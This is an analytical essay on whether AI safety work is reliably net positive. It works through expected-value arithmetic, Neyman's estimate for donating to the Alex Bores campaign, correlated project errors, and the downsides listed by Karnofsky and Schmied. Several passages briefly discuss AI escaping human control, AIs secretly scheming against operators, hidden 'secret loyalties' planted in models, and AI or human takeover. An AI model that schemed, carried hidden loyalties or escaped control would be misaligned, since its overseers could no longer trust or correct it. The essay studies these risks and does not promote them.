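# Whether AI safety work is reliably good in expectation, and why estimates of its net impact tend to be overconfident

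## What it means for safety work to be good in expectation

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some people in the field study how AI models work inside, test them for dangerous abilities or train them to behave as intended. Others draft rules for AI companies and press governments to adopt those rules. Most people in the field assume that this work does more good than harm. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, is among those who think they are too confident, because side effects that nobody counted could make the work harmful overall.

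Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition of the field: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on bias and privacy, although they observe that many researchers speak as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. The debate over net impact is mostly about catastrophic harms and covers more than research, so "safety work" here means research, testing, policy, advocacy or institution-building meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Both definitions depend on intent, so a project can qualify as safety work and still leave the world worse off.

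Suppose a team develops and publishes a method for making AI models follow instructions more faithfully, similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. The net impact of the team's work is the difference it makes to the world, counting both good and bad effects, compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would have found the same method eight months later, the team can take credit only for the difference made by having it eight months earlier. The team also has to subtract whatever good its members would otherwise have done with their time.

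Nobody knows the net impact in advance. What the team can try to estimate is its expected value, the average of the possible net impacts, each weighted by its probability. If the possible impacts are v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

The sign of a net impact is simply whether it is positive or negative, and "sign uncertainty" is doubt about which.

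Much of the doubt comes from second-order effects, which arise from other people's reactions to an action or to its direct result. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of mass unemployment from automation (first-order) and the political instability that might follow in response (second-order). He distinguishes second-order effects from what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone outside the activity. Factory smoke that drifts over a neighbour's washing is an externality, but it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

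The first-order effect of the team's work is that models obey more reliably. A reassured company might then release its models more freely. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), models a laboratory that responds to safety work by taking more risk, and finds cases in which the added risk cancels or outweighs the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the method cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% per release. Without the method, a company making ten releases would face an 18% chance of at least one accident. If the method leads it to make twenty, the chance is still 18%, and if it makes thirty, the chance rises to 26%. An obedient model is also a better product, so the method may also advance what AI systems can do, a side effect called a capabilities externality.

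The team cannot confidently list the possible reactions or state their odds, as a gambler at a roulette wheel can. It faces deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to attach to its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. All three may well apply to the published method. Researchers dispute whether obedience in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Nobody has good figures for how companies respond to safety advances. And people disagree about whether it is desirable for AI to do whatever its operators tell it.

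### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls a project "net positive" may mean that its expected value is positive, that it is more likely than not to help, that its expected value is positive under every reasonable set of assumptions, or that they would still be confident in it after learning more. Evidence for any one of these claims can leave the others unsettled.

Start with expected value and the probability of helping. Suppose that the team's method has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm (the units are arbitrary). Then

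0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 51 − 49 = +2

The odds are barely better than a coin toss, and publication is worthwhile on average. Now suppose instead that the method has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm:

0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 20 = 6 − 8 = −2

The method now helps in three cases out of five, but publishing it is harmful on average, because the harm in the other two is twice the size of the benefit. Saying only that a project will "probably help" leaves out how bad the other cases are.

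Safety work can also have a positive expected value when it is unlikely to help, since much of it may change nothing. If the method has a 90% chance of no effect, a 6% chance of +100 and a 4% chance of −100, its expected value is again +2, but it has only a 6% chance of helping. The odds that it helps are 60 to 40 only on the condition that it has some effect. People easily confuse the overall odds with the conditional ones. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin first asked whether a project could be 60% likely to be positive and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful. A few minutes later he gave 60/40 as his own estimate for some kinds of work, but added that almost all such work most likely has no effect in the end. These two later remarks are consistent only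 if the 60/40 estimate assumes that the work has an effect.

Expected value also depends on the assumptions behind it. The +2 in the even-stakes bet assumes a probability of 51%, and at 49% the expected value is −2. The 60/40 bet is sensitive to the size of the harm: its expected value is +2 if the harm is 10 units, zero if it is 15, and −2 if it is 20. An action is robustly positive only if it is positive in expectation under every reasonable set of assumptions. If informed people have decent grounds for figures on both sides of the break-even point, the work is not robustly positive, though the team's best guess may still be positive. RAND similarly looks for policies that hold up across many plausible futures rather than the policy that is optimal for a single best estimate.

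This standard is less demanding than it may sound, because it allows for a real chance of harm. If every reasonable estimate of the probability that a project helps lay between 55% and 80%, with equal stakes on both sides, the project would be robustly positive even though it might well backfire. The standard is also imprecise, because it depends on which assumptions count as reasonable. No action would pass if every conceivable assumption counted, and nearly all would if the only ones that counted were those the team finds natural. Much of the dispute about safety work is about where to draw that line.

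Resilience differs from robustness in that it concerns what one has yet to learn, rather than the assumptions already under consideration. *Credal resilience*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines it as the degree to which a credence (a degree of belief) is expected to change in response to new evidence, and illustrates it with two coins. A person has flipped coin A thousands of times and found it fair. Coin B may be biased, but the person has no idea in which direction. For each coin, 50% is a sensible credence that the next toss will land heads. Then each coin lands heads four times in a row. The credence for coin A hardly changes, because four tosses add little evidence to thousands. The credence for coin B rises by an amount that depends on what the person initially believed about its bias. If they initially treated every possible bias as equally likely, it rises from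 50% to 5/6, or about 83%.

A team that says "60% likely to help" after an afternoon's thought is like someone holding coin B. The number might be the right one to act on today even if it is unlikely to last. The wiki entry notes that low resilience usually makes further information more valuable, because new evidence is more likely to change the decision. Low resilience alone does not justify a lower estimate, because new evidence could raise the figure as easily as lower it. If the team already has reason to expect a downward revision, it should make that revision now.

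### How an estimate can be overconfident

Overconfidence about safety work can take several forms, and each calls for a different correction. The simplest is overestimating the work's expected value. A team might put its method's expected value at +10 when someone with no stake in the project, given the same evidence, would put it at +4, or −4. One cause may be motivated reasoning. A contributor to *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, a 2021 online discussion about risks of suffering on a vast scale, wrote that people who had spent a lot of time on AI safety, the contributor included, were probably biased towards believing the work was net positive. This is an insider's guess, but people have an obvious incentive to believe that their own work does good.

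An estimate can also have the right average but too narrow a range. Suppose the team reports that the net impact almost certainly lies between 0 and +20, when the range should be −80 to +100. If the average is +10 in both cases, someone who looks only at expected value will treat the two reports alike. But a team that believes the narrow range has in effect ruled out doing harm, so it has little reason to watch for early signs of trouble or ask an outsider's opinion before publishing.

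The hardest error to spot in an estimate is an omitted effect. The team's model may count accidents avoided and research hours spent but leave out the possibility that a government uses obedient AI to crush its opponents. The total can then be badly wrong even if every figure in the model is accurate. Widening the error bars on the listed effects does not fix this, because the omitted effect is still not counted. If the omitted effects are good as often as bad, and of similar size, including them would widen the range of outcomes without changing the average. If they are good or bad on balance, including them would also shift the average, possibly enough to change its sign. Deciding which case applies takes a separate argument, and the accuracy of the figures already in the model does not help settle it.

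### How far ahead, and for whom

An expected value also depends on which effects are counted. Over a year or two, the team might reasonably count the bad outputs its method prevented. Over several decades, it has to include how companies, governments and rival researchers reacted. Over the whole future of civilisation, it has to include who ended up in control of AI and what they did with it. In the same interview, Wiblin thought 60/40 was a fair estimate for some safety work judged over 20 to 50 years, but found 51/49 more realistic over a billion years. Karnofsky put the odds even closer to 50/50.

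Taking a longer view can lower an estimate that looked solid, because the near-term benefit may be small compared with the later consequences. Suppose the method brings an expected benefit of 10 units over the next twenty years, and that its later consequences amount to either +1,000 or −1,000. If the odds of the good long-run outcome are exactly even, the total is +10. At 49%, the long-run part contributes −20 and the total falls to −10. A shift of one percentage point in a probability that nobody can measure therefore outweighs the whole near-term benefit. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can reasonably set the long-run part aside, but it is most of the sum for someone who entered the field to safeguard the far future.

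The choice of whom to count works in much the same way. If only humans matter, a method that keeps AI under human control protects everyone who counts. If animals matter too, the estimate must include how they are affected by what humans who stay in control go on to do to farms and wild habitats, for better or worse. AI systems might also count. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, lists the possibility that future AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count in their own right, and says this would substantially reduce the value of preventing human extinction. This is presumably because a world without humans would still contain beings who matter. The instruction-following method could also harm the model directly, by training it to obey, if the model has interests of its own. Two people could therefore agree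 on every fact about the method and still disagree about whether its net effect is positive, because only one of them counts the model.

There are four competing views of the net impact of safety work. The most confident is that most of it is reliably good in expectation, because people who prepare for a danger tend to fare better than people who do not. Karnofsky thinks it is good by a narrow margin, with so many considerations pulling in opposite directions that the odds of helping are only slightly better than even. Some critics think safety work has done more harm than good, mainly by speeding up the development of the systems its practitioners feared. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody can tell. As the 2026 essay *The learning trap* summarizes his argument, people understand long-run consequences too coarsely to compare their options.

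## The view that safety work is reliably beneficial

The people most confident that safety work is beneficial accept that some projects backfire. They think that careful preparation is still better on average than not preparing, and that most of the feared side effects turn out to be small when someone tries to quantify them.

### Preparing against improvising

MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, asked whether safety work might make vast suffering more likely. An AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might kill everyone but would have little reason to create minds that suffer. An AI whose goals are close to human ones, but slightly wrong, might create many such minds. Safety work that brings an AI's goals closer to ours could therefore lead to vast suffering where there would otherwise have been extinction.

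The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who disclosed a conflict of interest, answered by comparing the problem to darts. The bullseye is peace and prosperity, some other parts of the board have very negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. Better aim could do harm if developers would otherwise miss the board. Byrnes thought they would hit it anyway, because every developer wants an AI that does roughly what they ask, and obvious techniques are enough to achieve that. He argued that better aim would then mostly bring the dart closer to the bullseye. He limited this claim to the type of AI he considers most likely. MichaelStJules doubted the claim even for that type, because the worst scores are also on the board.

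MichaelStJules also objected more generally that researchers get no strong feedback on whether they are making AI safer, so their judgments are open to motivated reasoning. Byrnes replied by imagining two equally skilled teams that receive the rulebook for a complicated new board game an hour before play. Team A studies it and rehearses scenarios, while Team B throws it away and watches television. Team A has had no feedback either, and some of its plans may be counterproductive, but Byrnes would still bet on it, "Because Team A is trying." He likewise thought it clearly better for a researcher to study what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's memory than for nobody to do so.

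The story is a good argument that planning can help even without feedback, but it is a weaker guide to the effects of published research. In the story, Team A keeps its notes to itself and both teams agree on what counts as winning. Safety researchers usually publish, so companies and governments can use the results for their own purposes, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. The story also compares planning with watching television, whereas AI developers would do some planning even without outside safety research.

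MichaelStJules conceded that unpublished research is mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes, but denied that this makes it good in expectation. Learning about errors that flip an AI's goals had led MichaelStJules to act differently and to feel less sure about nearly every other intervention. Publishing such an idea might draw attention away from more important problems, or it might encourage cooperation between people who worry about different problems.

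Byrnes then proposed sorting publications into two groups. Those in the first are good under some plausible beliefs and values and harmless under all the others, so researchers can publish them without further review. Those in the second are good under some plausible views and bad under others, so researchers should consider each one separately and perhaps change it to remove the risk and keep the benefit. He put most technical safety research in the first group and thought MichaelStJules would put almost all of it in the second. He expected governance projects to be risky much more often than technical research. MichaelStJules had quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who found nearly every AI project he investigated about as likely to do harm as good and ended up funding mostly research and training. Byrnes pointed out that Muehlhauser worked mainly on governance.

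Nobody has measured how much research belongs in each group. The cosmic-ray analysis probably passes the test, because it would be of little use to a company selling products or to a tyrant. The instruction-following method discussed earlier fails it, because obedient models are better products and better tools of repression. The research that companies adopt most eagerly may also be the most likely to change how they behave, so the harmless group could contain many papers and still have only a small part of the field's influence.

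Byrnes suggested continuing a project that carries some risk if it has a clear, specific and strong benefit, unless a careful search finds a comparably clear and strong danger. Similarly, a firefighter doesn't stop spraying a burning wall because wetting it might have some unknown effect. But firefighters know from long experience what water does to burning walls. The rule also gives vague harms no weight, which is reasonable only if equally vague benefits offset them.

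### Having no effect as the larger worry

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, listed ways his own research could turn out to have been bad for the world. He might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people of false conclusions, made irresponsible projects look respectable, made people worry less, or hastened the arrival of dangerous AI. Even so, he thought that for someone making a serious effort to do good, having no effect was usually a much bigger concern than doing harm.

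His reason was that, when he looked at the figures, the side effects people worried about were mostly too small to cancel a project's benefits. Changing the world a great deal usually takes deliberate effort, so an unintended effect is unlikely to be as large as an intended one. He granted that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight, through chains of events that nobody could foresee, but his claim covered only the harms that people can predict.

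Christiano applied this reasoning to the fear that safety work speeds up AI. Even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of a large field, whereas he was a much larger part of the safety effort. Suppose 10,000 people of equal ability work on advancing AI and 200 on making it safe. If a safety researcher also advances AI a tenth as much as a full-time developer does, she contributes 1/200 of the safety effort and about 1/100,000 of the progress. Her work does net harm only if AI progress as a whole does more than about 500 times as much harm as safety research does good.

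One participant questioned the assumption of equal ability. If safety researchers are right about AI in ways the rest of the field has missed, each may contribute far more to progress than other researchers do. If their ideas count 50 times as much, the threshold in the example falls from 500 to 10. Another participant observed that the people who set out to build AI were also trying to do something useful, which is a reason to keep looking for harm in that domain.

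Rob Wiblin's estimate of 60/40 over a few decades is an impression, with no calculation behind it, based on how safety work has changed. He told Karnofsky in the 80,000 Hours interview that a decade ago a project's effects had to pass through a "pinball machine" for years before they reached the real world, but that researchers now work on existing models and well-defined tasks. He had in mind efforts to align and secure models and to understand their inner workings. Karnofsky accepted that such odds become more reasonable as the scope narrows.

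### An explicit estimate: Alex Bores's campaign

Byrnes expected governance work to be riskier than technical research, and Christiano said his argument did not cover attempts to gain political power or defeat someone else's plans. A campaign for office is governance work and an attempt to gain political power, so it is a hard case for the view that safety work is reliably beneficial. One donor has published detailed figures for such a campaign.

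Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents. On 20 October 2025 he announced that he was running for the U.S. House of Representatives. The same day, Neyman (2025) argued in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* that donating to his campaign was one of the best available ways to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

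Neyman put Bores's chance of winning at 20% and first estimated how much money would change it. The district is safely Democratic, so only the party's primary mattered, and extra money would matter only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. Neyman used a rough statistical model of the candidates' vote shares and an expected turnout of 90,000 to estimate a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He guessed that each extra vote would cost $300 in advertising, so spending $300,000 would gain Bores 1,000 votes and add 1.6 percentage points to his chance of winning.

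Two adjustments followed. Early money helps a candidate win endorsements and may discourage rivals, so Neyman counted a launch-day dollar as worth 2.5 later ones. He then took off 10% because a super PAC opposed to AI regulation might react to Bores's fundraising by spending more against him. (A super PAC is a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with a candidate.) The cost of one percentage point, with his rounding, comes out as follows:

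$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000  
$190,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ $75,000  
$75,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $85,000

To estimate the value of a victory, Neyman made four more guesses. Three were that wise rather than unwise decisions by the U.S. government would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for about 10% of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. The fourth was that the result should be doubled because Bores might later hold a more powerful post.

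0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

On these figures, donating the legal maximum of $7,000 on launch day raises Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points and lowers existential risk by roughly one part in six million. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 1,300 lives, which explains how such a small probability could justify a strong recommendation.

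Neyman took second-order effects more seriously than most people who make estimates of this kind. He based the 10% discount on what would happen if Bores raised an extra $1 million. He put an 80% chance on the super PAC being in the race anyway and spending about $300,000 more in response, and a 5% chance on the extra money drawing it into the race, where it would spend $2 million. He treated a super PAC dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donation, so the two cases offset 6% and 2.5% of the benefit, and he rounded the total up to 10%.

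Neyman also counted harm to the donors' own careers. Political donations are public, and he thought the administration was probably rejecting some job applicants for having given to Democrats. He estimated a 10% chance that a donation would keep a technical researcher from getting a government job they seriously sought, and a 20% chance for a governance researcher. He still judged the donation worthwhile for most technical researchers, but because of this risk he advised junior policy researchers not to give if they had no history of donating and some interest in government work.

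In *Epistemic spot check*, Michael Dickens checked the first half of the calculation and thought its structure very reasonable. He replaced Neyman's single-number inputs with ranges. For money given after launch day but before 2026, he estimated a 50% chance that a percentage point cost between $36,000 and $380,000. The equivalent range from Neyman's figures was $49,000 to $210,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. Dickens suspected that the 10% discount for the super PAC's reaction was too low but had no evidence for a better number. He put off assessing the value of a victory.

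The sign of that second half is the most open to doubt. Neyman's 2% is an average, and he did not show what chance of making Congress worse went into it. A reader of his post suggested that Bores might resist a ban on frontier development more firmly than an ordinary Democrat would, because he had called safety "the pro-innovation position" and seemed to favour racing to build AI. He could then raise the odds of moderate rules but lower the odds of strict ones. The reader still thought Bores might be better than the average Democrat on balance, but found it unclear.

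In November 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future declared Bores its main target. By the following April, Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, 2026). He thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable national coverage, an effect his original discount had left out. He also thought the group's real aim was to make an example of Bores and frighten other politicians away from AI safety, rather than to win the seat, and his contacts in Washington told him this was working.

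Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reported a result of 39% to 35% with most votes counted. At the turnout Neyman had expected, a four-point gap is about 3,600 votes, well outside the range where he thought extra donations could matter. The defeat does not refute his estimate, since he had always thought Bores was more likely to lose than win.

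The spending is more informative. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that, according to election records, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, about four times the $2 million in Neyman's calculation. Nobody knows how much of that spending was a reaction to donations. If both of Neyman's spending figures were four times too low, the discount would rise from 8.5% to 34% and the cost of a percentage point would rise to about $115,000. A donation would still be worth making if the rest of the estimate were right.

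A defeat could do more damage to the case by frightening other politicians. Suppose a victory does B units of good and a well-publicised defeat does D units of harm. At the original 20% chance of winning, the campaign is worth 0.2B − 0.8D, which is negative if D is more than a quarter of B. Once the race has begun, however, the same fear makes a donation more valuable, because the money makes defeat less likely. Donating could therefore have been right even if the campaign was a mistake. D may also be small, since the super PAC could have made an example of someone else.

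Evidence on how much fear the defeat caused is thin and mixed. Transformer reported that Lasher had support from the outgoing congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Other politicians therefore had good reason not to credit the super PAC with his victory. In his victory speech, he said he would not take cues from AI companies on either side about protecting jobs and children. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November's general election. Those losses should make the threat less frightening, although candidates lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

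### Whether doubling the field must help

Single projects like the Bores campaign are hard to judge, but Wiblin argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that the field as a whole should be easier. He asked Karnofsky to imagine twice as many people working on each kind of safety research and on governance, and said it seemed harsh to give such an expansion only a 51% chance of making things better. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would probably be higher, because noise falls as the sample grows. He had been speaking about a person choosing one project, and he added that someone trying to double the field might do so counterproductively.

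A simple model shows how much depends on whether the projects go wrong independently. Suppose that each new project is 51% likely to help and that its possible impacts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its average impact must then be about 0.025 standard deviations above zero, a standard deviation being the usual measure of spread. If n projects have the same spread, and the correlation between the impacts of any two is ρ, then

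probability that they help in total = Φ(0.025 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| New projects | Independent (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 99% | just under 60% |

If projects are independent, Karnofsky's reply works as he described. But with a correlation of only 0.01 between projects, the probability never passes 60%, however many projects the field adds. Each project's impact consists of an average benefit, luck specific to that project, and an error shared by all projects. At a correlation of 0.01, the spread of the shared error is a tenth that of a project's total impact, but still four times the average benefit. Adding projects averages out their individual luck but does not reduce the shared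 error.

Safety projects could easily share errors of that size. Many assume that the main danger is an AI escaping human control. If the greater danger is a small group using obedient AI to seize power, better methods of control could do harm wherever companies adopt them. Many also assume that companies won't respond to safer models by releasing them faster. If companies do, many technical projects lose value together. People who read the same arguments and apply to the same funders are likely to overlook the same things, so a correlation of 0.01 may well be too low. At 0.1, the ceiling drops to 53%.

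Anticorrelation, which Karnofsky also mentioned, has the opposite effect. One group might try to concentrate AI in a few closely supervised projects while another tries to spread it widely so that nobody can seize power. If concentration is a mistake, the first group does worse than expected and the second does better. If each side has 500 projects and a shared error helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other, the error cancels, and the chance that the 1,000 projects together do more good than harm returns to about 79%. This assumes that each side's work still does slightly more good than harm on average, since two groups that merely undid each other's work would achieve nothing.

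The calculation also assumes that every project has some effect, whereas Wiblin thought nearly all safety work would have none. If only one project in a hundred has any effect, about ten of 1,000 independent projects would matter, and the chance that they help overall, given that some matter, is about 53%. Each project's chance of helping makes a larger difference. Wiblin thought some technical work was 60% likely to help over a few decades. If every project were that likely to help, 1,000 of them would be about 99% likely to help overall, even with a correlation of 0.01.

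Correlation does not change the expected value. In both columns of the table, a thousand projects are worth a thousand times as much as one, so a funder who cares only about expected value should support the expansion as readily at a 59% chance of helping in total as at 79%. But the expected value is positive only because each project in the model is slightly more likely to help than to harm. If each were 49% likely to help, 1,000 independent projects would have only a 21% chance of helping in total, and doubling the field would make harm more likely. Wiblin started above 50% on the grounds that people have some ability to tell which projects are beneficial.

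## The view that safety work is good by a narrow margin

Karnofsky also puts the odds that a safety project helps only slightly above one half. In his interview with Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published on 30 October 2025, he called the long-run odds "worse than 51/49" and said that people will always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. He expected that as people learn more, the odds would look more like "50+ε%", where ε is a very small positive number. He still called AI safety a great, high-impact cause and said he was excited to work in it, though he had to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact would be negative.

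Karnofsky has a large personal stake in the subject. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and one of its seven founders. In the interview, Wiblin put the family's stake at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* gave a much larger figure. All seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Karnofsky said that he has never cared about money, that he didn't expect anyone to believe this, and that listeners shouldn't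 trust people who work at AI companies.

It is hard to say which way such a stake would bias his view. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate doubts about safety work, since they apply to his own job. But if nobody can be confident about an AI project's net effect, critics can't be confident that Anthropic does harm, which is convenient for the company. Karnofsky sounded surer when he argued that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, the overall result would be bad, even though progress would slow slightly, which he would welcome other things being equal. By his own standard, that judgment deserves the same doubt as any other claim about what helps in the long run.

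### The 49% he never gave

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, opens with the claim that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote labels this a paraphrase and quotes his actual words. He gave no figure for the chance of harm, and he rejected 51/49 odds over the whole future of humanity as too favourable.

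The paraphrase also implies that every project that fails to help does harm, although most may have no effect. If nine projects in ten change nothing and the rest are split almost evenly between helping and harming, the chance that a given project does harm is about 5%. Over billions of years, few actions have no effect at all, so the chance of harm could be close to a half. But that would be true of nearly anything a person does, so it would be odd to present it as an admission about AI safety.

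### How a good alignment project could do harm

Karnofsky used alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as his example because it sounds unobjectionable. Suppose researchers find a way to detect whether an AI is secretly working against its operators, and to train it not to.

People might get excited about the method and drop another approach that would have worked where this one fails. Karnofsky described something similar in hiring. He said that when a company's safety researchers leave, the company tends to move people into safety from the teams that make its models more powerful. A safety researcher who joins such a company may therefore only free a colleague to go back to making models more powerful.

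A method that works fairly well could still lead people to wrongly consider the problem solved and move on. Wiblin suggested, and Karnofsky accepted, that a method that works very well brings a different danger, because an AI that is reliably loyal to its operators is more useful to operators who want to seize power. Karnofsky fears a takeover by AI or by the wrong people, and he thinks that reducing one danger can increase the other. He added that humans in sole control might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose.

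His most radical doubt was whether humans should stay in control. AI systems might be wiser or kinder than we are, in which case alignment research would have helped an intellectually unsophisticated species permanently impose its ideas on the universe. He granted that more sophisticated minds might instead be worse by human standards, and he objected to people who feel confident either way.

These possibilities show that a well-meant project could do harm, but they don't show that harm is nearly as likely as benefit. Most of them could also work in the opposite direction. An exciting new method may draw people away from a worse approach rather than a better one, and a test that catches an AI scheming could alarm a company instead of reassuring it. Some of these possibilities are also harder to check than others. Researchers could find out whether companies relaxed after adopting a particular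 safety method. But they couldn't settle whether a universe run by AIs would have been better than one run by people, which may matter more over a billion years than all the other questions together.

### Policy and personal friction

Wiblin asked how widely control over AI should be spread. Having few projects and strict rules makes a misaligned AI less likely, while wide access makes it harder for any one group to seize power. Karnofsky replied that most things that affect policy push the world toward either tighter or wider control, so their chance of doing harm approaches 50%. Most work on AI affects policy, even alignment research, because governments will respond to how tractable the problem looks. Legislators might leave companies alone after a promising result, or confine advanced AI to a few licensed laboratories after a discouraging one. He didn't think it was safe to keep a government's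 options open either, since nobody knows how it would use them.

The argument gives 50% odds only for someone who has no idea which way the world should move. A person with good evidence that power over AI is already too concentrated would have better odds when working to spread that power. For the argument to hold, the project's effect on policy must also be large compared with its other effects, and a single alignment paper may hardly influence legislators.

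Karnofsky accepted that some measures reduce both dangers. One that he favours is protecting AI models from sabotage and from "secret loyalties", meaning hidden instructions to serve someone other than the official operator. A human spy could plant such instructions, and so could an AI that helps to build its successors. Wiblin objected that good protection could remove a deterrent to an AI arms race. People at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had suggested that China and the United States might hold back if each feared that the other had sabotaged its models. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen, but thought it also very possible that both countries would race ahead regardless, each worried that the other was about to take the risk. He still thought that making models harder to sabotage could be good.

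He has revised one of his own views in the direction he predicts. Around 2020 he was enthusiastic about unusual forms of corporate governance that would let an AI company sacrifice profit, partly because he was desperate for something that looked solid. By 2025 he was less positive, though he didn't think them useless, because he had seen how such arrangements can go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash. One example from his own recollection is weak evidence for a claim about everybody, but it illustrates how an idea can look robust mainly because the alternatives look worse.

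Harm can also happen on a much smaller scale. Karnofsky said he had heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed someone at the wrong moment. If that person later makes an important decision about AI, the annoyance could matter more than the research.

### Bed nets over a billion years

Wiblin objected that annoying people is a hazard in every line of work. Karnofsky thought the problem was somewhat worse in AI because people disagree about which direction is good. In global health, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but whatever someone is trying to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite, so it is easier to make enemies.

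But he attributed more of the difference to scope. Someone who hands out bed nets against malaria and counts the children who survive the next few years can be fairly sure of doing good, but judging the same nets by their effect on every future generation is, in Karnofsky's words, "a complete mess", with the odds of doing good very close to 50/50. AI safety looks so uncertain chiefly because people enter the field to influence the far future. He advised anyone who wants a small but robustly positive impact to consider global poverty or farm animal welfare.

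A donor who switches from funding AI safety to funding bed nets still faces uncertainty about the far future, because bed nets affect it too. Leaving those effects out of her estimate may be sensible, but that choice needs its own defence. It would be unfair to conclude that bed nets are the safer bet by judging them over ten years and AI safety over a billion.

### Schmied's list

Elias Schmied took Karnofsky's remarks as the starting point for *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, posted on 19 June 2026. He wrote it because he knew of no good list of the downsides of safety work in general, and he included only risks he takes seriously. Some overlap with Karnofsky's, such as false security, human takeover and the dilemma over centralising power. Schmied added that bad regulation could make things worse, AI policy could raise the risk of conflict between great powers,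 and activists could turn people against their own cause.

Other entries concern the AIs themselves. Schmied suggested that if powerful AIs behave like people playing a role, efforts to control them could make them resent their "oppressors" or leave them less mentally healthy. Controlling them could also cause vast suffering if they are moral patients. He worried that the safety field might lose some of its integrity and clear thinking as it becomes larger, more professional and more mainstream. The last entry is that safety work speeds up AI through its research, recruitment, funding and the attention it attracts. He wrote that safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

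The length of the list is not a measure of the danger, because Schmied attached no sizes or probabilities to the individual risks, and some of them exclude each other. For example, concentrating power may help a would-be dictator and dispersing it may help terrorists, but a single policy is unlikely to do much of both.

Schmied explained in a footnote why he had left out several other risks:

- **Slowing only the careful developers.** He thought events had partly refuted this fear, because Anthropic had taken the lead and people worried less about China overtaking the United States.
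- **Stories of AI doom in the training data.** Models learn from a great deal of other text, and later training pushes them away from simply imitating it.
- **A future that contains more suffering than happiness.** AI would most likely spread through the universe even without us, so he saw no argument here against safety work in particular.
- **Crying wolf.** Many safety advocates avoid confident predictions of doom, so he didn't expect them to lose credibility if doom fails to arrive.
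- **Effects outside our world.** If we live in a simulation, he guessed that a good outcome inside it would also be good for whoever is running it. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that nobody has grounds for guessing at the motives of such alien beings.

The first of these exclusions depends on which company is ahead in 2026, so a change in the rankings could bring the risk back. The third does not account for the possibility, which had worried MichaelStJules, that some AIs would fill the universe with more suffering than others.

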